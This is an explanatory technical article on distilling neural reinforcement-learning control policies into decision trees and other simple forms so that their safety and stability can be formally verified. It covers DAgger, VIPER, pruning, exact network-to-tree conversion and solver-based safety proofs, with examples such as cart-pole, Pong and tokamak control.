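# Distilling learned control policies into forms that can be verified

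## Learned controllers, proofs about them, and what distillation changes

Policy distillation trains a simple controller to imitate a complicated one, usually a neural network produced by reinforcement learning. One reason to do this is that engineers can often prove how a machine will behave under a short formula or a small decision tree when they cannot do so for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. The method combines control theory, which supplies the notions of stability and safety, with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

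### Policies, plants and return

A policy, or controller, is a rule that maps measurements of a system to an action on it. The physical system is the plant, and the equations that represent it in a proof are the plant model. The policy and plant running together form the closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, the model is a function f that maps the state x and action u to the next state f(x, u). Substituting the policy's action π(x) for u gives a single map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), so questions about the closed loop become questions about applying g repeatedly.

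Two small plants serve as running examples. The first is next x = 1.2x + u, where the target is x = 0. With no control (u = 0), any deviation grows by a fifth at each step, so an error of 0.01 passes 1 after 26 steps. The controller u = −0.7x gives next x = 0.5x, which halves the error at each step. The second is cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. Its four state variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Cart-pole is a standard test problem, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) includes it among the tasks on which it compares verification tools.

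Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, normally in a simulator. A reward scores each step; in cart-pole it is usually one point for every step the pole stays up. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. The training algorithm runs the current network, identifies which actions led to more return than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. It optimizes the average return over the sampled episodes, so the worst case plays no direct part.

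Good average performance may not be enough for a controller in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields. An elongated plasma behaves much like the one-line plant in that a vertical displacement grows exponentially unless a coil counteracts it. An uncontrolled displacement can put enough load on the vessel to damage it. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy with four layers of 256 neurons in simulation. It then took over control of vertical position in more than ten real discharges, with a mean error of typically 1 to 5 millimetres. On the DIII-D tokamak, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, ran a smaller network 4,000 times a second to convert raw magnetic signals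 directly into commands for 18 coils. The evidence for both controllers is experimental.

### What people try to prove

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish verification, which seeks to show that a system meets its specification in every case, from falsification, which searches for a counterexample and guarantees nothing if it finds none. Verification therefore needs an exact statement of the property, and a few such statements recur for controllers.

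Safety over a fixed number of steps is the most modest of them. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines it for a set of starting states, a horizon of T steps and a set of unsafe states that may differ from step to step. The loop is safe if no trajectory is in the unsafe set at any step from 0 to T, whatever bounded disturbance acts on the plant. The paper's full specification also requires every trajectory to reach a goal. A loop that is safe for T steps may become unsafe at the next step. For example, suppose the one-line plant starts anywhere between −1 and 1 with no control applied, and |x| > 2 is unsafe. After three steps |x| is at most 1.73, so the loop is provably safe for three steps, but at the fourth |x| can reach 2.07.

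Proving that a system stays safe forever requires an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, checking that one step from any state in the set stays in the set proves safety for every future step. Under u = −0.7x, the interval from −1 to 1 maps into the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, so it is invariant. For plants in continuous time, a barrier function h serves the same purpose. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on the edge, and the condition ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some positive α, means h can decrease no faster than at the rate αh. This rate is zero at the edge, so h cannot decrease there and the state cannot leave the set.

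Stability means that the system settles at its target. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some positive κ, at every x in an invariant set. All trajectories from that set then converge to the target, so the set lies inside the region of attraction, which consists of all starting states with this property. If each step halves x, for example, V(x) = x² works because each step multiplies V by 0.25.

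Regions of attraction matter once the actuator has limits, as real ones do. Suppose the one-line plant accepts only actions between −1 and 1, and the controller clips −0.7x to that range. At x = 5 the plant would move to 6 without control, and the strongest possible action brings it back to exactly 5. From any larger x, the state grows without bound under every controller. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval from −5 to 5, and a claim of stability without a region would be false. Verifiers work most easily on boxes, but the set where V stays below some level ρ is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore check at every point of a box that either V(x) ≥ ρ, which puts x outside the set that the claim covers, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

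Local robustness of the action concerns a single decision. It holds if the policy chooses an acceptable action for the measured state and every state within sensor error of it. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the network must not score "forward" above both turns for any lidar reading within the noise.

Robustness is a property of the network alone, so checking it doesn't require knowing how the robot moves. The tools for checking such properties are the most mature in the field. All the other properties above belong to the closed loop, which makes them very different from robustness. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state. As an extreme example, the controller u = 0 for the one-line plant passes any robustness test because its action never changes, yet the state still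 diverges.

A closed-loop proof needs a plant model, and it applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. Xing and colleagues had unusually good reason to trust their model, because they rebuilt its matrices every 10 milliseconds from measurements of the discharge being modelled. They still had to scale the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another, and add noise, to bring simulation and experiment closer. In one of the two, the uncorrected model tended towards large excursions or loss of control under the same control law that had kept the real plasma's oscillation bounded. The model was too pessimistic in that case, but an overly optimistic model would be worse for a proof, because the proof could then cover a controller that fails on the real machine.

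### Reachable sets, and why large networks are expensive

The most direct way to check safety over T steps is to compute the reachable set, which is all the states the loop can be in at each step. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that the exact computation is intractable for nonlinear plants under neural control. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe over those T steps. If it contains any, the check is inconclusive, because the loop may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too loose.

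Bounds can be very loose even when the system is linear. Take next x = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.7x and x between −1 and 1. A naive calculation separately bounds 1.2x between −1.2 and 1.2 and u between −0.7 and 0.7, then adds them to get a range from −1.9 to 1.9. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The naive method does not account for the dependence of u on x. When it is repeated, its interval nearly doubles at each step while the true one halves, so its bounds grow without limit even though the loop is stable.

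One standard remedy is to carry linear formulas in x through the calculation instead of plain numbers, so that 1.2x − 0.7x cancels to 0.5x. Another is to cut the starting set into pieces and bound each piece separately. Cutting the interval into twenty equal pieces brings even the naive bound down to 0.57. But twenty pieces along each axis of cart-pole's four-dimensional state make 160,000 boxes, and each further variable multiplies that number by twenty. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are still inconclusive, a strategy known as branch and bound. alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, combines both remedies and processes tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor.

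Neural networks add their own source of looseness. Many consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If a neuron's input has the same sign over the whole set of states under study, the neuron is linear there and needs no case splitting or approximation. If the sign can vary, the verifier must either treat the two cases separately, which can double the work for each such neuron, or enclose the bent graph of the ReLU between straight lines. For an input between −1 and 1, the tightest straight upper line passes through 0.5 at an input of zero, where the true output is 0. Each neuron enclosed this way introduces such errors, which carry into later layers. Marzari and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for the network alone, so the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the network's size.

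Verifying a closed loop means analyzing the network once per time step, so undecided neurons accumulate. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, for its exact method, the complexity of the reachable sets grows in proportion to the total number of undecided neurons. That number depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. The tokamak policy, for example, has 1,024 neurons across four layers, and one of the 250-millisecond simulated tests that Xing and colleagues ran takes 2,500 control steps. A proof that unrolled the loop over that test would contain about 2.5 million copies of neurons.

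Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the leading closed-loop solvers could not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous machines. Solvers that propagate sets of possible states step by step lose too much precision, and those that encode the whole loop as one optimisation problem with binary variables do not scale to large networks. Their algorithm applies the branch-and-bound method used in network-only verifiers to the closed loop, and they report significant improvements. These limits are a practical reason to make the controller smaller before trying to prove anything about it.

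### Imitating a teacher

In distillation, the original high-performing controller is called the teacher and the simpler one is called the student. The student might be a decision tree, a short program, a polynomial or a network with a few neurons. It can replace the teacher on the machine, or engineers can verify the student while the teacher keeps running. In the second case, they must also show that what they proved about the student holds for the teacher.

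Plain imitation treats the task as ordinary curve fitting. It records the states the teacher visits and the teacher's action in each, then fits the student to those pairs. But the student's own actions determine which states it reaches next. Suppose the one-line plant has settled under u = −0.7x before recording starts, so every recorded x lies within 0.01 of zero. A student that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 0.007 on these data, and a fitting procedure with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept it. When this student controls the plant, x leaves the recorded range within a few steps.

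Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a student picks a wrong action with probability ε on the states the teacher visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. The bound is quadratic because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and a mistake can spoil all the remaining steps by putting the student in states for which it has no examples. With T = 500 and one error in a thousand, the bound is 250, half of the worst possible cost. Some problems do show this quadratic growth.

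Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins like plain imitation, by fitting a first student to the teacher's trajectories. Then it runs the student, records the states the student reaches, and gets the teacher's action for each one. It adds these new pairs to the old ones, fits a new student to all the data, and repeats the cycle. At the end it keeps the student that does best on validation. On the one-line plant, the first round with the all-zero student would record states such as x = 0.5 along with the teacher's action of −0.35, so outputting zero would no longer fit the data.

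Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human driver as teacher and a linear steering rule as student. Under plain imitation, more laps of human driving did not reduce how often the student fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the student trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because its teacher always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed what to do when standing right in front of one.

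DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly cTε, where c is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover quickly, c is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If it cannot recover, for example because the pole has tipped too far, c can be as large as T and the improvement disappears. In this bound, ε also has a different meaning. It is the error of the best available student on all the states that the successive students visited, and a very simple student may be unable to match the teacher across such a wide range of states. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss or a fitting procedure with an equivalent guarantee, which the usual ways of growing a decision tree do not obviously provide.

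A neural teacher suits DAgger better than a human one because it can label a million states, far more than a person could before tiring. But it also returns actions for states far from its training data, where there is little reason to trust them, and the student learns to copy those actions along with the rest. Later variants refine DAgger. One of them, VIPER, fits decision trees and gives more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm.

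### Fidelity, return, proof and readability

Writers on distillation tend to recommend a student for one of four merits and let the reader assume the rest. Fidelity is how closely the student's actions match the teacher's, averaged over some set of states. Return is how well the student does the task. A proven property is a statement proved for all the states in some set, under some plant model. Readability is whether a person can follow the rule and predict what it will do. None of these implies another. The one-line plant is enough to show this for the first three, and later sections test the links between all four on real students. In the table, the return is minus the sum of |x| over an endless episode that starts at x = 1.

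| Controller | Largest disagreement with the teacher for \|x\| ≤ 0.01 | Closed loop | Return | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7x (teacher) | 0 | next x = 0.5x | −2 | provable with V = x² |
| u = −1.2x | 0.005 | next x = 0 | −1 | provable with V = x² |
| u = −0.21x | 0.0049 | next x = 0.99x | −100 | provable with V = x² |
| u = 0 | 0.007 | next x = 1.2x | falls without limit | false |

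The three students differ from the teacher by similarly small amounts on the recorded states, but they perform very differently. One outperforms the teacher, one is stable but has a return fifty times worse, and one loses control of the plant. A bound on the disagreement at every state the closed loop can reach would be far more useful than an average over recorded states, but fidelity scores rarely give such a bound.

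High return is not a proof either. A cart-pole policy that survives 1,000 random test episodes may still fail in up to about 3 of every 1,000, at 95% confidence, and the failures may all come from one corner of the state space that the tests rarely sampled. A loop can also have a property that no available tool can prove. The naive interval calculation, for example, failed to prove the stability of a controller whose stability is easy to show by hand.

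Readability is the easiest of the four to mistake for the others, because a rule that fits on one line looks trustworthy. All four controllers in the table are equally easy to read, including the one that does nothing. Verification does not require a readable rule, and a verifier can analyze a tree with thousands of leaves that nobody would read.

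## Turning a neural policy into a decision tree

A decision-tree policy picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. Each internal node compares one measurement with a threshold, for example "is the pole's angle at most 0.02 radians?", and the answer determines the next node. The path ends at a leaf, which holds an action. Verifiers handle trees well mainly because all the states that reach the same leaf form a box in state space and get the same action.

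Oblique trees test a weighted sum of several measurements at each node. An ordinary tree is the special case in which only one weight at each node is nonzero. Suppose a good cart-pole rule is to push right whenever the angle plus half the angular speed is positive. An oblique tree can represent this rule with one test, while an ordinary tree has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase, and each step adds more nodes.

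### Why trees need a teacher

The standard way to grow a tree is CART (classification and regression trees, 1984). Given a list of states, each labelled with the correct action, CART finds the single test that best separates the actions. A common measure of how mixed a group of states is, the Gini impurity, is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group labelled with action k. For example, ten cart-pole states, five labelled "left" and five "right", have an impurity of 0.5. A test on the pole's angle that splits them into groups of four-to-one and one-to-four lowers the average impurity to 0.32. A test on the cart's position that splits them three-to-two and two-to-three lowers it only to 0.48, so CART puts the angle test at the root. It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it never revisits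 a test it has chosen, but each search is fast.

Reinforcement learning provides no such labels, only rewards. Neural networks can still be trained this way because a small change in a weight slightly changes the action probabilities, so the training algorithm can work out which direction improves the return. A small change in a tree's threshold leaves the action unchanged in most states and switches it completely in a few, so there is no useful gradient. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) gives this discreteness as the reason that gradient methods cannot set a tree's thresholds or weights. A change at the root also changes which states reach the nodes below it.

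*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares two ways of training a decision tree on cart-pole. An older method, which trains the tree by trial and error, had reached a return of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. The paper's own method trains a neural network first, then uses the network's actions as labels for CART to fit a tree. A tree trained this way reached the full 200 with one test and two leaves.

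### How VIPER works

Their algorithm, VIPER, is DAgger with CART as the fitting procedure and a change in how much each state counts. The change uses information that a human teacher could not easily give. Many reinforcement-learning networks estimate an action value Q(s, a), which is the return to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and the teacher takes over afterwards. The value V(s) is the return to expect if the teacher acts from s onwards. VIPER gives each state the weight

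w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is how much the worst action would cost there.

Suppose a cart-pole episode has 150 steps left. If the pole is nearly upright, the teacher can recover from a push in either direction, so both action values are 150 and the weight is 0. If the pole is almost too far tilted to recover, the wrong push might end the episode in 3 steps, which makes the weight 147. Once the pole is certain to fall, the weight is low again, because even the teacher can do little better than the worst action. The tree therefore uses few nodes to copy the teacher in those states.

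In each round, VIPER collects data as DAgger does. The current tree controls the plant (in the first round the teacher does), and VIPER adds the visited states to the dataset, labeled with the teacher's actions. It then samples a new training set from the whole dataset, picking each state with probability proportional to w(s), and CART fits a new tree to this sample. A state with weight 147 appears about 147 times as often as one with weight 1, so it counts about that much more when CART fits the tree. Because the weighting happens in the sampling, ordinary CART software works unchanged. After the last round, VIPER tests all the trees in additional episodes and keeps the best.

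Some teachers, such as those trained with policy-gradient methods, have no action values and only output a probability for each action. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the action value. This measures the teacher's confidence, which may differ from how much the choice of action affects the return. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (July 2026) instead used the gap between the teacher's two highest action scores, and kept the name VIPER for the result. The two substitutes can give very different weights to the same state. If the teacher gives two actions a probability of 49.5% each and a third 1%, the logarithm gives the state a high weight because of the third action, but the gap is zero, so the state would never be sampled. A score for "VIPER" in a recent paper may therefore come from a somewhat different algorithm.

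### The performance bound

The cost of a policy, J(π), is the negative of its return. Bastani and colleagues start from the identity that a student's cost exceeds the teacher's by exactly T·ℓ(π), where T is the number of steps and ℓ(π) is the average of V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) over the states that the student itself visits. The student's shortfall is therefore the sum of the losses from each of its actions, where each loss is calculated as if the teacher took over afterward.

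The bound for the best student π̂ from N rounds is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + Õ(1),

where π* is the teacher and Õ(1) is a remainder that grows at most logarithmically. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if N is of the order of ℓ²T² log(1/δ), where ℓ is the largest possible weighted loss in any state. The quantity ε is the lowest average error that any policy of the permitted kind can reach on the states that the successive students visited, with each mistake counted w(s) times.

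DAgger's bound on the lost reward is cTε, where c is the most reward that one wrong action can lose in any state. VIPER's bound omits c because its ε already weights each mistake by how much reward could be lost in the state where it happens. Suppose T = 200, c = 200 and the tree makes one mistake in every thousand steps. DAgger's bound is then 40. VIPER's bound is at most 0.4 if the tree makes mistakes only in states where w(s) is at most 2, but it rises to 40 if every mistake happens where w(s) = 200.

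The theorem doesn't strictly cover decision trees, because its proof inherits DAgger's conditions on the fitting procedure. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure for fitting trees meets these conditions, and they describe refitting CART to all the data so far as a heuristic. A conference reviewer asked how such heuristics affect the theorem, but the published paper doesn't work this out. The identity holds for trees, as for any policy, but it doesn't guarantee that CART will find a good tree.

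### Why agreement is the wrong target

The paper includes a small example in which the student that agrees more with the teacher is far worse. Picture a corridor with positions numbered from −9 to 9, a start at 0 and a limit of 30 steps. Position 9 pays 29.5. A side room below position −8 pays 30, and the only way in is the action "down" at −8. Nothing else pays anything, and choosing an action that isn't available ends the episode. (These numbers come from setting the paper's k to 9 and its α to 0.5.)

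The teacher walks left to −8, goes down and earns 30. A student that always goes left copies the teacher until −8, but then walks past the side room to −9 and earns 0. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at every position from 0 to 8 but earns 29.5.

| Student | Disagreements in the ten positions it visits | Disagreements weighted by w(s) | What its actions actually lose | Return |
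|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always right | 9 | 270 | 0.5 | 29.5 |

Going right loses so little because the teacher could still turn round and reach the side room. Even from position 8, which the student reaches after 8 steps, the teacher could get there in 17 more steps. Only the last step, from 8 to 9, loses anything.

Bastani and colleagues use the example to show that the actual loss ranks the two students correctly while a count of disagreements does not. But VIPER's weights also rank them incorrectly, as the weighted column shows. The worst action in each position from −8 to 8 loses the full 30, so VIPER gives every disagreement the same weight, whether or not the student's action was harmful. VIPER's final comparison of returns would catch the error, but only if "always right" were among the trees it had produced.

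### Tree sizes on Pong

The best-known evidence for VIPER comes from the Atari game Pong, which has 21 rounds and scores from −21 to 21. The teacher averaged a perfect 21 over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, using CART for both, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
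| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

DAgger's trees are 4 to 27 times as large as VIPER's. "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" suggests that VIPER does better because it prioritizes critical states. This is plausible, but one reviewer wanted to see how much of the difference came from the weighting. Both methods need much larger trees to gain the last point, and VIPER needs six times as many nodes for a score of 21 as for 20.

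The teacher was a deep Q-network that took the screen's pixels as input, while the tree took a state that separate code extracted from the image. The paper describes this state as seven-dimensional but lists eight variables: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. The tree therefore replaces the network's choice of actions but not its image processing, so a proof about the tree does not cover errors in the extracted variables.

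The 769 nodes were not a minimum either. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, did not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance. *SPOT* (2025) points out that if the teacher's policy is too complex for a small tree, imitating it will work poorly, even when a simpler policy would do well. In the corridor, always going right needs no tests and loses less than 2% of the return, but training a student to match the teacher does not select for that policy. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), one method that trains trees without a teacher significantly outperforms VIPER at small sizes.

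The same difficulty appears on harder tasks. *DiPRL* reran VIPER in May 2026, and the trees matched their teacher on cart-pole but scored 164 to the teacher's 283 on a simulated lunar landing.

### Other targets for the tree

Imitating by cost predates VIPER. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, judges each action by the expert's expected future cost after it, rather than by whether it matches the expert's choice. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives its bound, whose error term is the cost of the student's action minus that of the best action. Ranking the corridor students by this difference gives the correct order. *Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, trained the tree to reproduce the teacher's action values and derived the actions from those.

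*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) builds the actual loss from taking an action, V(s) − Q(s, a), into CART. At each node, the method, Dpic, sums this loss over the states for every action and looks for a test that leaves each side with an action whose total loss is low. When the same action has the lowest total loss on both sides of every possible split, every split gives the same combined loss, so that loss can't be used to choose between them. Dpic therefore uses the entropy of the losses, which still distinguishes between such splits.

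Dpic also learns only from the teacher's episodes, without running the student. This works if the student visits mostly the same states as the teacher, but a small tree may not. A second version therefore adds a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. Unlike in plain imitation, the purpose of agreement here is to keep the student in states that the data cover.

On three simple control tasks with six tree sizes each, one of the four variants of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of the 18 cases. The comparison somewhat favours Dpic, because it had four entries against three rivals and the strength of the penalty was chosen by the resulting return. One of the wins was also by only 0.4 points out of about 82. The more interesting result is on Pong, where Dpic matched VIPER's return with tree size limited to 80 and visited states much closer to the teacher's (0.09 against 0.34 on a standard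 measure of distance between distributions). A version of VIPER that used only the teacher's episodes stayed equally close to the teacher's states but had a return of −7.6, compared with 21 for Dpic. Even if the limit of 80 refers to leaves, such a tree has at most 159 nodes, far fewer than the 769-node tree from 2018.

Later researchers also changed the form of the student. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, which divides the state space among several trees, beats VIPER on both fidelity and return. For continuous actions, such as a motor torque, one fixed action per leaf is too crude. *ORCAID* (July 2026) fits a linear formula to the teacher's actions at each node and stops there if the mean squared error is small enough. Otherwise it reduces the number of dimensions, draws many candidate planes through randomly chosen data points, and splits along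 the plane that leaves the smallest error on the two sides. The corridor problem applies here too, because the target is closeness to the teacher's action and an error of a given size counts the same whether or not it is dangerous.

*MAVIPER* (2022) and *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extended VIPER to teams of agents, but some work still trains trees only to match the original policy's decisions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026) fitted CART to 100,000 recorded decisions, minimizing the number of mismatches. The trees had about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20.

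### Pruning

Trees of that size are hard to read and slow to verify. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from a distilled tree with up to 1,024 leaves and cuts it back. The simplest step merges two neighbouring leaves that hold the same action. This doesn't change the policy, so any proof for the old tree also holds for the new one. The paper's other methods change the policy, so a verifier would have to check the tree again.

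The most successful of these methods counts how often the tree uses each node while controlling the plant, and removes the least-used nodes first. Some rarely used nodes are essential, for the same reason that VIPER weights its states, so the method runs the pruned tree after each cut and measures its return. It accepts the cut if the return has dropped by no more than a set amount and is still above a fixed minimum. If a batch of cuts fails this test, the method splits the batch in half and tests each half separately, repeating this until it finds the essential nodes.

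On a lunar landing task with continuous control, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32 leaves. Part of this may be noise, because the reported spread was between about 90 and 160 points. With that much spread, a cut can pass or fail the acceptance test by luck. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that had overfitted the data. The acceptance test measures average return, so pruning could remove the branch for a rare but dangerous state without changing the result much.

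### Exact conversion

A proof about an extracted tree doesn't automatically hold for the network that the tree imitates. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by converting the network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state, in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. They prove that such a tree exists for any fully connected ReLU network that scores a finite set of actions and takes the highest-scoring one. The tree's tests are oblique, meaning that each can compare a weighted sum of several state variables with a threshold. Because the tree and the network compute the same function, engineers can verify the tree and run the network.

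The construction starts at the root with the whole state space. Beginning with the first layer, it looks for an undecided neuron, one whose input can be positive in some of the states and negative in others, and makes the sign of that input the test. The neuron is linear on each side of the test, so the input to the next undecided neuron is also a linear function of the state and can be the next test. Once no neuron is undecided, the scores of all the actions are linear too. If two actions can each have the highest score, the sign of the difference between their scores becomes a test. If only one can, the node becomes a leaf with that action. At every step, a linear program checks whether any state satisfies all the conditions so far, which keeps the algorithm from creating branches that no state can reach.

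In the paper's example, a network with inputs x₀ and x₁ has one hidden neuron, which outputs x₁ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. The tree first tests whether x₁ ≤ 0. If so, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, and action 1 has the highest score. If not, the third score is x₁, so a second test compares x₁ with 0.001 and leads to action 1 or action 3, giving the tree three leaves in total. Describing the network to a solver requires an extra variable for the neuron and several constraints on it, while the tree relates the state to the action directly.

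The number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs and layers. For a cart-pole network with four inputs, two actions and one hidden layer of 8 neurons, the formula in the proof gives an upper bound of 652 nodes. A second layer of 8 raises it to about 106,000, and two layers of 64 give about 1.8 trillion. Real trees can be much smaller than the bound, but exact conversion still keeps all the complexity of the network's behaviour, most of which extraction discards.

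Converting a tree into a network doesn't have this problem. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) turns a tree with k tests, m leaves and n inputs into an equivalent network with n + 1 + m + 2k nodes. Gradient descent can then train the network, and the trained network can be converted back into a tree.

Chang and colleagues converted each of their test controllers to a tree in under a minute, then computed reachable sets step by step for both the network and the tree. The computation was up to 21 times as fast with the tree on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. The networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 8 neurons in the cart-pole examples they describe. When they instead encoded the whole run as a single problem, the gain was modest. For a MountainCar network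 with one hidden neuron, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds on runs longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. On cart-pole, it could not get past 10 steps with either.

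## Proving that a decision-tree policy is safe

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree is a box of states that all get the same action. A verifier therefore only has to work out which boxes the state can be in, then compute where those states go under each box's action. For a neural network, it has to bound an action that varies with the state.

### Cutting and moving boxes

The verifier starts with the set of initial states. It cuts this set along the boundaries between the leaves' regions, moves each piece one step forward under its leaf's action, and repeats the process with the results. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the cutting is exact and needs only a few comparisons.

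Suppose a tree with a single test controls the plant next x = 1.2x + u. It outputs 0.6 if x ≤ 0 and −0.6 otherwise, and x starts between −1 and 1. The verifier splits this interval at zero. On the left half, the next x is 1.2x + 0.6, which ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, and the right half gives the same range. Plain interval arithmetic is exact here because u is constant on each piece, whereas for u = −0.7x interval arithmetic nearly doubled the interval at each step. After the second step, the two pieces range from −0.12 to 0.6 and from −0.6 to 0.12. Both lie between −0.6 and 0.6, so that interval is invariant and the proof covers every future step. But the tree does not stabilize the plant, because it sends any state just above zero to almost −0.6.

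The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of pieces. If every piece overlapped every leaf, a tree with L leaves would produce Lᵀ pieces after T steps, which is over a million for two leaves and 20 steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), a method for verifying trees and repairing those that fail, drops duplicate boxes and boxes that lie wholly inside another, as long as the same action produced both. In the example, this leaves two pieces at every step. Dropping a box cannot change the verdict, because the remaining box covers every state in the dropped one. *VESPA* never merges neighbouring boxes into a larger one. Merging would save memory but could add states that the loop cannot reach.

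When a state has several dimensions, the states reachable from a box in one step usually do not form a box. For example, if a car's position increases by its velocity at each step, and both start between 0 and 1, the next position is between 0 and 2, but it can be 2 only if the velocity is 1. The possible next states form a slanted parallelogram, and the smallest box around it also contains impossible states, such as position 2 with velocity 0.

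König and colleagues offer zonotopes as an alternative. A zonotope is a symmetric shape defined by a centre and a list of directions, and a linear step turns it exactly into another zonotope. But cutting a zonotope usually leaves pieces that are not zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues use boxes for cart-pole, where the tree switches actions often. They use zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, the version of the car-in-a-valley task with continuous motor force, because the car's position and velocity are strongly coupled.

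### Several steps as one formula

A verifier can instead write the whole run as one logical formula and pass it to a solver. The formula contains a copy of the state for every step. For each leaf, it requires that if the state is in the leaf's box, the next state follows from the leaf's action. It also requires the run to violate the safety property. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, the loop is safe for the number of steps encoded. Any satisfying values it finds describe an actual failure under the plant model, because the formula doesn't over-approximate the run.

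However, the number of possible leaf sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a compromise that encodes a few steps at a time and computes the reachable set after each group. This is often more tractable, but errors carry over from one group to the next, so the sets can become too large to prove anything.

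Bastani and colleagues used the single-formula approach in 2018 for two of their VIPER trees. One tree had 31 nodes and played a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. It played perfectly in tests, and they wanted to prove that it never loses, however long the game. They reduced this to checking whether a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the paddle never misses.

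The solver, Z3, found a counterexample: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network lost from other states. They found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action where the tree had chosen badly. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game rather than the policy. For each repair, Z3 proved that the system never loses, and every check took less than 5 seconds. The first repair is easy in a tree because the new test changes the action only in the states it selects, whereas adjusting a network's weights can change its output almost anywhere.

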